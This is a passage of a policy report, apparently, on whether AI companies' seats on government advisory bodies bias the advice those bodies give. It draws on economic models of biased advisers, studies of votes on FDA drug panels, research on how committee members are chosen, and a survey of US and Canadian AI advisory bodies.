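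The threat stops working when the danger is above 0.6, because the critic would have to ask for a rule stricter than the scale allows. Officials then learn only that the danger is between 0.6 and 1. Even so, the error falls to about 0.0053, compared with 0.0608 when the developer is the only adviser and 0.04 when officials let the developer decide. If the developer and the critic can rebut each other in a longer debate, officials may be able to learn the whole truth.

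But Krishna and Morgan found that two extremists with opposing biases reveal nothing, whether they are consulted together or separately. An extremist in this example is someone whose bias is at least half the length of the scale. Someone who opposes every safety rule and someone who would ban every model each give the same advice however great the danger is, so officials learn nothing about the danger from consulting both.

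### Evidence that officials can check

Officials are in a better position when an adviser can hide evidence but not fake it. Suppose every developer can show officials a trusted test result. Those with the best results will show them. Officials will then suspect that the silent companies did worse, so the next best will show theirs too, and so on until only those with the worst results stay silent. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a single interested party may be enough to inform a decision-maker who reasons this way and knows enough about the subject and what the party wants.

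If officials are naive or poorly informed, competition between advisers is not generally enough to fix the problem, although it can be when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the condition in Milgrom and Roberts's work, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants it known.

An AI council made up of developers could give reliable advice about the cost of a safeguard but say nothing about an attack that gets past every developer's safeguards. A company that already runs a cheap safeguard may want officials to know about it, but no developer would gain from a public discussion of a weakness they all share.

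Treating silence as bad news also works poorly in AI. A company protecting trade secrets would withhold them whether or not the evidence was reassuring, so officials can't infer much from a redaction.

So far, we have assumed that the adviser already has the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied what happens when someone has to find it, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain the argument clearly. A government often can't verify how hard an adviser has searched, so it has to base rewards on the decision that follows. An adviser who finds arguments on both sides may leave the decision unchanged, just as if the adviser had found nothing.

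Suppose a search on either side of a policy question finds evidence 40% of the time, and a single adviser earns a reward only if the policy changes. Searching one side gives the adviser a 40% chance of the reward. Searching both raises that chance by only 8 percentage points, to 48%, because the findings sometimes cancel out. If each side instead has its own advocate, who earns a reward only if that side wins, an advocate who searches while the other is also searching has a 24% chance of winning. An advocate who doesn't search has no chance, so the incentive to search is three times as strong as the single adviser's incentive to make the second search.

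Beniers and colleagues add that it matters whether the advocates search at the same time or in turn. When both search at once, one may give up after hearing that the other has found something. If one goes first and the other then replies, the government can pay for the reply separately, though the decision takes longer. An AI council could ask companies to set out the costs of a rule and then give a critic time and money to answer, so that both sides of the question are researched.

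### Where AI companies disagree

Applied to AI, these models suggest that disagreements between companies are informative. The clearest recent case is US export controls on advanced chips. Nvidia loses sales when it can't sell to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has pressed for tight controls. In November 2026, its chief executive again called for "holding the line" on them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

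Both companies understand chips well, and each would gain by exposing errors in the other's case. Nvidia has reason to show officials that Chinese firms can manage without its products, and Anthropic has reason to show that they can't. Neither speaks for the public, but the Krishna and Morgan result requires only that their biases lead them away from good policy in opposite directions.

Open weights divide the industry differently. A developer that publishes its models' weights, as Meta did with its Llama series, loses a great deal if the law restricts publication. Developers that sell access through their own services lose little and may be glad to see free competitors disappear. They have a motive to show officials how easily users can strip the safeguards from open models, and their opponents have reason to point out how often people get around the safeguards on closed ones. Chip makers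 have reason to side with open release, since everyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it.

Officials learn more from the wording the companies draft on government approval before release than from the companies' general positions on it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

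Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the most direct pressure, but evaluators would still want the next contract. BagheeraAltered notes in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) that only a federal judge could halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

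Anthropic called these "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two House members, and argued that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law. The company then promised to revise its draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

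Six weeks later Amodei published five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The outline includes government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. This seems stricter than the October draft. Anthropic may have changed its mind or responded to criticism, or it may be stricter in essays than in legal text.

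The published evidence doesn't settle whether developers' support for testing is sincere. But even a company that sincerely supports testing can write a threshold that no test result is likely to meet. Its bias is easier to see in the threshold than in its general support for testing, which is a reason to worry about who drafts an advisory body's recommendations.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump with a background in venture capital, called the November plan "regulatory capture". His charge implies that Anthropic wants rules that are too strict, presumably because they would hurt its competitors more, whereas Hashim had accused the company of wanting rules that are too weak.

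Officials can apply the Crawford and Sobel result only if they know the direction of an adviser's bias. If Anthropic wants weak rules, its warnings deserve more weight than its reassurances, and if it wants strict rules, its reassurances deserve more. Officials who can't tell which it wants should discount both and look for evidence that doesn't rest on the company's word. The direction may also differ between rules. A company could favour strict limits on everyone's training speed but a high bar for blocking its own products.

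*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. If the aim were just to protect that lead, rivals ought to have objected, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. That counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. However, all three companies might gain from a slower and cheaper race, especially if the rules also burdened newcomers, and praising an essay in September doesn't commit anyone to the details of a law in November.

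### Where their interests coincide

Rivals who disagree about pacing or chips may still want the same outcome in other parts of safety policy. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The claim may be correct, but officials learn little when the head of an AI company makes it, and would learn little more if other developers agreed. Chip makers and cloud companies would also lose sales in a pause, so adding them to a council wouldn't bring in anyone with a business reason to argue for one.

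Developers also share an interest in making it legally hard to block a model, limiting their liability for harm, and having a say over what outside evaluators publish. Most of them would benefit from a single federal law that replaces stricter state ones. On these subjects, a council with ten companies is close to Krishna and Morgan's case of advisers with the same bias. The same council might be quite informative about export controls, so its makeup has to be judged by the questions the government plans to ask.

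### How well the models fit a real council

The critic in Krishna and Morgan's model keeps the developer honest because it knows exactly how great the danger is. Most real critics of the industry know much less. A campaign group that can't tell a danger of 0.4 from one of 0.5 will object too often or too rarely, and a developer can ignore the threat of an objection if its own advice doesn't affect whether the group objects. Giving critics information may therefore help more than giving them seats alone, and public-interest tripartism rests on the same reasoning. Rival developers know the technology better than campaigners, but they lack access to each other's unreleased models. Embedded evaluators have that access, though they are bound by agreements with the companies.

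Developers don't know the true danger either, as the uncertainty among Anthropic's researchers suggests. So an honest adviser can be wrong, and officials who later discover the error can't easily tell it from a lie.

These models also assume a one-off game, whereas a council meets every few months. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who deals repeatedly with the same biased adviser and learns how accurate the advice has been, which gives the adviser some reason to be truthful. Developers on a standing council have a similar reason to protect their reputations. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as long seen as the safety-minded company and now on the defensive, but its reputation suffered only because somebody leaked the draft.

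Reputation works best as a check on advisers when the facts come out soon. If a company says that a test will delay every release by six months, officials can find out within a year whether it was right. If it says that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, they may never know, since years without a disaster would also be likely if the true chance were one in a hundred. Repeated meetings therefore do much more to keep companies honest about the burden of a rule than about the risk of rare, extreme harm.

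Advisers' concern for their reputations can also make their advice worse. Krishna and Morgan describe work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen on experts who care only about looking right. When these experts speak in turn, later speakers may set aside what they know and repeat what earlier ones said. A council member who has seen a worrying result might stay quiet after three respected colleagues have called the risk small. Regular meetings also let rival companies trade favours by staying silent about each other's weak safeguards. The models don't measure how strongly these pressures affect real people. The voting records of US drug panels are better evidence of that.

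## Do industry seats change the advice, or do governments pick advisers who agree?

When an advisory body with many industry members recommends what industry wants, there are two possible explanations. The members may have changed the advice by arguing, voting or drafting in their own interest, or officials may have wanted that advice from the start and appointed people who already believed in it. In the first case, a different membership would probably have produced different advice and perhaps a different policy. In the second, officials could have reached the same policy without the body, which mainly let them cite prestigious supporters.

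The best evidence of influence would come from comparing members who answer the same question with the same data but have different financial ties. Even then, companies may form ties with experts who already like their products, so a researcher would also want to know how the same people voted before they took the money, or what happened when a new law removed everyone with a tie. To detect whether governments pick advisers who agree with them, a researcher needs to know who else could have had the seats. A list of rejected applicants would be ideal, and a register of the groups active in the field is next best. It also helps if the appointing officials change, as when a new president takes office.

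No one has put this evidence together for AI councils. Researchers have collected parts of it for drug panels, US federal committees in general, EU committees and trade committees.

### How drug advisers vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults panels made up mainly of scientists about many of the drugs it is considering. Members vote on specific questions, and a favourable answer benefits the company that wants to sell the drug, known as the sponsor. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

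Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). Odds are the chance of a favorable vote divided by the chance of an unfavorable one, so this doesn't mean that favorable votes were 49% more common. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

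| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Chance of such a vote, if it is 50% without ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not reliably different from no ties) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |

The conversion is an illustration, but the third row fits the figure Pham-Kanter later gave at a conference. Members with a tie to a sponsor may be about 10 percentage points more likely to favour approval, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

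Ties to several companies had no such effect. The Milbank Quarterly's own summary, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), adds that members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members who had taken nothing. Members with ties only to competitors showed no detectable bias, although they should have voted against the sponsor if money simply bought votes. Perhaps a scientist with many clients doesn't depend on any one of them. The experts whom every company wants may also be harder to impress.

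The voting record doesn't show why exclusive ties go with favourable votes. A company chooses its own advisers, and it is unlikely to fill its advisory board with scientists who think poorly of its research. The largest ratio in the table is therefore also the one that the company's choice of advisers could most easily explain.

The effect on decisions is probably small. At the median meeting, about 13% of those present had reported a conflict, so a panel of 15 might include two of them. If each were 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the sponsor, the sponsor would gain a fifth of a vote on average. When researchers recounted the votes from 76 earlier product meetings without the conflicted members, no outcome changed. Conflicted members can still affect the outcome when a vote is close. In December 2011 a panel voted 15 to 11 that the benefits of Yaz and Yasmin, two contraceptives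 made by Bayer, outweighed their risks. At least four members of the majority had financial ties to Bayer, and without those four the panel would have split 11 to 11.

Changing the definition of a conflict of interest can reverse its apparent effect on votes. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to do so. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted their votes better than their finances did. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also linked voting tendencies to members' associations with advocacy groups, so outside ties other than industry money matter too.

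Cooper and Golec also compared votes before and after an act of Congress effectively removed members with financial conflicts. Votes for approval became more common, though they should have become rarer if those members had been pushing drugs through. The average expertise of the members also fell sharply, and specialists may notice flaws in a trial that generalists miss. Other changes could have affected the votes, so the comparison doesn't prove that conflicts are harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that they were the main reason panels voted for approval.

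The loss of expertise is an example of what McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, call the "shared pool" dilemma, in which government and industry want the same scientists. The 92 FDA advisers in their study generally thought the committee process was impartial, but admitted that it was hard to recruit people who were both qualified and disinterested. The shared pool also makes influence hard to measure. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, point out that industry ties may be correlated with relevant expertise, so an apparent effect of money could be an effect of knowledge. They collected data on members' degrees, ages, specialities and scientific work to help separate the two.

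*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect their votes, with some studies finding no significant association. The data also have a common weakness, since the FDA learns about conflicts from a form that members fill out themselves (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026).

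### People who speak but don't vote

The review found a much more consistent link between financial conflicts and support for a drug among members of the public who testify at panel meetings. About a quarter of these speakers disclosed conflicts, most often consulting fees, research funding or shares. Those who did were more likely to testify in the drug's favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Several studies suggested that conflicts became less common among panel members after a 2007 law, but Gentilini and colleagues found no similar decline among speakers.

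A newer analysis of testimony appears to show a smaller effect. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports that 82% of speakers supported approval, and that those with conflicts were 11% more likely to support it than those without. The two sets of figures are closer than they seem, because when nearly everyone says yes, a modest difference in support produces a large odds ratio. If 80% of speakers without conflicts supported a drug, an odds ratio of 3.0 would correspond to 92% support among those with conflicts.

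Support was highest, at 99%, among patients and relatives with experience of the drug. Patients who got better on a trial drug don't need a company's money to praise it. But if the company pays for them to travel to the meeting, and not for patients who got worse, it changes what the panel hears without changing anyone's mind. The same concern applies to the patient and consumer representatives who sit on the panels, some of whom may belong to industry-funded groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines these ties.

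### Whom officials appoint

Governments can also choose whom to hear. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires US committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, tested whether committees meet this requirement. They took a random sample of 2,500 people who served on federal committees between 1997 and 2017 and used their political donations to place them on a left-right scale. Only 1,081 had donated often enough to get a score.

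The members leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. A new member's expected score differed by 0.61 points between Barack Obama's presidency and George W. Bush's, on a scale that runs roughly from −2 to 2. That is about the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The views of Congress had no comparable effect, even on committees it had created.

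Feinstein and Hemel then looked at when agencies use their committees. In departments where the permanent staff lean left, policy committees held about 14 more meetings a year under a Republican president than under a Democrat. In departments with conservative staff, they held about seven fewer under a Republican. The average for all departments was 24. The creation of new committees followed a similar pattern, though the evidence on spending was weaker. Feinstein and Hemel found little support for rival explanations, such as agencies seeking outside help because they were short of money or had faced public criticism. Political appointees seem to turn to outsiders most when they disagree with their own experts.

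For example, Les Aspin had criticised the exclusion of women from combat when he was a congressman. When he became defence secretary in 1993, views in the armed forces were mixed. The head of the Air Force told a Pentagon advisory committee that it would be "a mistake to open up bombers and fighters to women". The committee disagreed and recommended that Aspin open combat aviation to women immediately. Aspin could then cite an official committee's advice to counter the general's.

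Advisers don't always give officials the support they may have hoped for. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under George W. Bush, asked a committee to examine the Clinton administration's stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. The committee agreed with the findings of the agency's permanent staff, and Whitman adopted the limit. It is easier to believe that advice influenced a decision when officials didn't welcome it. By contrast, the US Transportation Security Administration accepted 26 of 28 recommendations from an aviation security committee in 2015, which could mean that the committee was persuasive or that it recommended what the agency already planned to do.

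Donation scores are a crude tool for studying industry's role. They measure party leanings, and a chip executive and a union official can support the same party but want opposite rules for AI. More than half of the sample had no score. Some of the shift between presidents may also come from people refusing to serve an administration they dislike. Even so, the study is strong evidence that a legal duty of balance doesn't stop presidents from appointing people who think like them.

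### A pool full of companies

Industry can also dominate an advisory body when officials neither favour it nor particularly want its advice. *Biased access?* (Rasmussen and Gross, 2014) compared the members of the European Commission's advisory committees with the EU's register of interest groups, a rough list of the groups that could have been chosen. Business dominated the committees, but the Commission didn't generally favour business groups when it selected members. Groups organised at the European level had an advantage, especially on permanent committees. Larger lobbying budgets also helped, though how much varied by type of group.

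Business can dominate an advisory body without being favoured if it makes up most of the pool of candidates. If 70 of the 100 groups that follow a subject are companies or trade associations, an official who picked names at random would give them about 70% of the seats. The resulting body isn't evidence of favouritism, but its advice could still be one-sided. Officials who want a different mix have to seek out other groups deliberately.

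The people lobbying on AI policy were already mostly from industry in 2023. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI that year. One of their interviewees said industry accounted for 77% of the European Commission's registered high-level meetings on AI. But Rasmussen and Gross found that business access varied considerably between policy areas, so their general result may not hold for AI.

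This result is also about who gets a seat. Redert and Bursens (2024) note in *Understanding bias better* that researchers have mostly studied whether business gets more seats on the advisory councils of EU agencies, leaving open whether the councils' work is biased.

### Companies that don't need a seat

Counting seats becomes even less reliable when a company has other ways to reach officials. Lee and You's *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking* examines the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements and has about 27 advisory committees. From 1997 to 2017, the study followed 167 firms with an interest in trade whose former employees or lobbyists had worked at the agency at some point.

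In a typical year, about a third of these firms had a seat on one of the committees. When one more person with a connection to a firm joined the agency, the firm's chance of having a seat the next year fell by about 5 percentage points. Connected firms also filed fewer lobbying reports and spent less on lobbying. This counts against the explanation that the agency was keeping them off its committees to look fair, because Lee and You reasoned that the firms would then have lobbied more to make up for it.

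Lee and You attribute the decline to the firm having less to explain, because a former employee already understands its products and legal problems. The decline was clearer when the official had a law degree or had joined on a higher salary. They also filed a freedom of information request for the names of everyone who had applied for a committee seat, which would have been the best evidence for separating the firms' choices from the agency's. The government replied that no such records existed.

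Lee and You measured participation, not policy, so they can't show that the connected firms got what they wanted. They could also trace the careers of only 459 of the agency's 825 officials. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a company without a committee seat lacks influence. Even if an AI council includes no developers, the government it advises may employ former staff from several of them.

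Hiring government staff may help companies win seats. Microsoft hired the top aide of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, as a policy executive. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums, in 2023. A company of Microsoft's size might have had two places without the hire.

### How AI companies find allies

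The most detailed account of how AI companies influence US policy comes from interviews that Wei and colleagues held with experts in early 2024. The experts most often named agenda-setting, followed by advocacy, which came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. Nine experts brought up information management, such as withholding facts about a model while publicising its best uses. Seven mentioned the status that executives and engineers have among politicians.

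A former congressional staffer said companies can exert influence more quietly by backing people who already sincerely believe what suits the industry, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their views. Other interviewees gave examples of this backing, including invitations to join advisory boards, endowed professorships, grants that free academics from teaching, and partnerships with universities. An academic who believes that regulation would hold AI back can then become much better known than an equally able colleague who believes the opposite.

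This blurs the line between influence and selection. An official seeking a respected independent expert may choose in good faith from a list that companies helped to shape years earlier. The expert may have little or no conflict of interest to declare and may say exactly what they think. A study like Pham-Kanter's, which compares the votes of members with and without ties, would miss most of this influence because it happens before anyone votes.

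Companies can also influence how people discuss a subject. The same former staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else, and compared arguing with them there to debating the military about its own statistics. An expert at a technical research organisation thought companies had by far the most influence through the appearance of an industry consensus, because governments often defer to it. An advisory body can create that appearance more easily than a trade association, since its report also carries the names of academics and officials.

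Advisory councils come up directly only once in the published account, in a footnote where an EU researcher warned that too many industry members could enable capture. Wei and colleagues did not interview anyone who worked for a developer, and they set out to study harmful influence, so they can't say how often companies improved a policy. Their interviews record what people close to AI policy believed about the companies' methods when no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the US, the UK or the EU.

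Newer work has more examples but doesn't show that the companies changed policy either. Birhane and colleagues looked for 27 established patterns of corporate capture and found that AI companies use methods similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*).

### From drug panels to AI councils

A drug panel uses trial data to answer narrow questions about one product, and its vote is recorded. An AI council usually writes a long document on a broad subject. Nobody records who asked for a sentence to be softened, and a topic that no member raises leaves no trace. So even if a developer's staff were as biased as the FDA's conflicted members, their influence would be harder to see and might consist of omissions.

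The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over either. US government rules bar committee members from meetings that could affect their financial interests. The FDA has allowed exceptions, but most voting members of its committees report no conflict, and the most common conflicts are a consulting contract or some shares. A developer's executive on an AI council may have a salary, a large shareholding and a career that all depend on one company. If exclusive ties matter, their effect should be larger on AI councils, but the drug studies don't show how much larger.

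The reassuring result about members with several ties is even less likely to apply. A sponsor's competitors may lose sales if the FDA approves its drug, so an adviser paid by both the sponsor and a competitor has conflicting interests. Mandatory safety testing would affect every AI developer at once, so each additional shareholding gives an adviser another reason to oppose a costly test. The drug result is a better guide to questions on which AI companies' interests conflict, such as export controls on chips or the publication of model weights.

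The finding about speakers applies more easily to AI bodies because, like New Jersey's committee, they also hear from people who have no vote. A government could remove every developer from such a body and still get much the same advice if the outside contributors didn't change.

Cooper and Golec's results are a warning against excluding everyone with any tie to an AI company. A government that did this would lose many of the people who understand frontier models, and the remaining members might be easier to impress. The pool of experts shared by companies and governments is probably smaller in AI than in medicine, since so much of the work happens inside a few companies.

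Feinstein and Hemel's results on selection need the least adjustment, because they studied federal committees of many kinds, including those that give broad policy advice. On present evidence, the appointing government's views probably predict the general direction of an AI council's advice better than the members' finances do. Members may have more influence over details that ministers don't follow closely, such as the threshold at which a testing rule applies. If this is right, a change of president should change what US advisory bodies recommend on AI, even when companies keep about as many seats.

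## What have industry-heavy bodies in the United States and Canada advised on AI?

Companies have held many of the seats on AI advisory bodies in the United States and Canada, but AI developers have held only a few. Most of the advice has favoured voluntary measures, public spending and faster adoption. Governments often asked for this kind of advice, so the table lists each body's mandate next to its output. It groups members by their main job when they joined, though several would fit in two groups.

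| Body | Members | Mandate | Output | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | 15, including four from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle; a former Google chief executive was chair | AI and national security | Final report, March 2021 | Took up several proposals, including shared computing for researchers |
| Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board (2024–2025) | 22: ten from technology companies, three from other companies, six from civil society and research, three public officials | AI in critical infrastructure | Voluntary framework, November 2024 | Published the framework, then dismissed the board |
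| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, March 2026) | 13 at first: 12 technology executives, one university physicist | Science and technology in general | AI risk report, commissioned in October 2026 | Nothing to adopt yet |
| Canada's AI Strategy Task Force (2025) | 26 at launch: more than half from business, about a quarter from universities | Ideas for a national AI strategy | Separate submissions by members | Released a strategy in June 2026 |
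| Canada's National Council on AI (October 2026) | 13: seven from business and investment, three from research, three current or former public officials | How to carry out and update the strategy | Nothing to judge yet | Nothing to adopt yet |
| Canada's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group (2025) | Led by researchers | Risks of AI systems | Little public advice | Unclear |
| California's working group on frontier models (2024–2025) | Three leaders from Stanford, Berkeley and a think tank, with a team of scholars | How the state should govern frontier AI | Report, June 2025 | Passed SB 53, which follows part of the report |

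None of these bodies is developer-dominated by number of seats. Even on the Homeland Security board, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, developers held about a quarter of the seats.

### Earlier American bodies

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired it. In its final report, the commission urged the government to spend far more on AI research, support domestic chip production and speed up military use of AI. It also recommended a publicly funded computing resource for researchers, and the government began piloting one in 2024.

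Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, discusses the researcher Meredith Whittaker's criticism of that last proposal. The commission presented it as "democratizing" AI research, but in Whittaker's view it steered public money towards research that suited the industry. The proposal partly passes the test of putting the public aim first, because university researchers do lack computing power, whoever profits from supplying it. But cloud companies gain if the government rents machines from them instead of building its own. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were all represented on the commission, so the choice between renting and building needed a second opinion from someone with no financial interest in it.

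The National AI Advisory Committee, which began work in 2022, had a broader membership. The head of a non-profit chaired it and a Google executive was vice-chair. In its first report, in 2023, the committee urged wider use of a voluntary risk-management framework that the government had already written.

In the Senate, Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023. The chief executives of leading developers came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI but left most of the rules for committees to work out. Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI.

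Public hearings in the same period relied on much the same people. Leach studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found that their shared account of AI made other ways of governing it seem anything from infeasible to anti-American. Leach is a critic of the industry, and a study of language can't show that other witnesses would have changed any senator's vote.

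### The Homeland Security board

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board. According to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*, its members included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and Northrop Grumman, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. Civil rights and technology policy groups also had seats. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, chaired the board and deliberately excluded social media companies, so Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had no seat.

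The board's job was limited to advising on how to protect power grids, transport, factories and other critical infrastructure from AI-related attacks and failures. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework that it had written with the board. The framework divides responsibility among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, the owners and operators of infrastructure, civil society and government. It recommends that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, look for biases and weaknesses, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. It also recommends that cloud companies vet their suppliers, protect their data centres and watch for suspicious activity.

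The framework is fairly accurate, partly because it makes few claims that could be false. It lists good practices but doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is or what any practice would cost. Officials need those estimates from developers more than anything else, so the board seems to have made little use of what its best-informed members knew.

Its coverage was better than the state committees'. It dealt with attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and design failures, and it told developers to look for dangerous capabilities before anyone got hurt. It did not propose giving the government the power to stop a release. A board on infrastructure could reasonably leave that question to others, but five of its members led or represented companies that such a power would affect.

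The framework reveals less about disagreement. Civil rights lawyers and chief executives put their names to the same text, and a reader can't tell which of them wanted stricter wording or what they gave up to get agreement. It is easy to agree on a voluntary text because a company can support a practice without promising to follow it.

It is harder to tell whether the framework put the public aim ahead of members' gain. Independent assessment costs developers money and can embarrass them, so their support for it is some evidence that it did. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the government test their models, so for them the recommendation mostly described existing practice. Members would have given up more by specifying which models needed an assessment, who could carry one out and what should happen if a model failed.

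The framework did best on usability. A water company could find its own duties without reading those of a chip maker, which neither Alaska's nor Georgia's committee offered. But the framework set no deadlines and did not require anyone to report whether they had followed it.

The members' influence on the text is uncertain. The department had published the same three categories of risk in April 2024, before the board first met, and the secretary chaired it. Officials may have supplied the content and used the board to win the companies' support, which would still be useful for voluntary guidance. Nobody had time to find out whether it worked, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

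### The president's science council

Trump's own science council has many more technology executives. Scientific American counted 12 technology executives and at least nine billionaires among the first 13 members. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist. The American Institute of Physics called the membership an apparent "striking departure" from the councils of Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden. The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance. The January 2025 order that set it up requires members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise" (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026). In February 2026, before Trump named anyone to the council, members of Congress wrote to its leaders to ask for more openness about it (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026).

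The council is industry-heavy, but only two of its first members, Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, have close ties to a frontier developer. Many of the others come from chip, cloud and investment companies, which also gain from more training runs.

The co-chairs, David Sacks and the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, may matter more than the members. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News that fears of harm from AI were "becoming a panic". *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) reports his view that developers should be the ones to make their products safe. A month later, the government asked the council he co-chairs to assess the risks of AI.

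The request came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials whose formation Trump announced after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) describes. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the council on three areas:

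- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those with both civilian and harmful uses;
- "model control and accountability".

The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It said it would talk to frontier developers throughout, so companies without a seat on the council will still be able to give it their views.

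This set of questions is better than most advisory bodies have had. The third area seems to cover AI systems that escape their developers' control, which none of the 18 state reports discussed. Officials chose the subjects, so executives on the council can't quietly drop the ones they dislike, though they can still give superficial answers.

How officials will use the answers is less promising. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites the White House as saying that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The leaders told the companies that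 "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but did not say what the penalty would be.

Clayton said the work builds on an accord that Trump and AI executives signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump calls the accord "morally binding". The companies had therefore agreed on the starting point with the president before the official advisers began to write.

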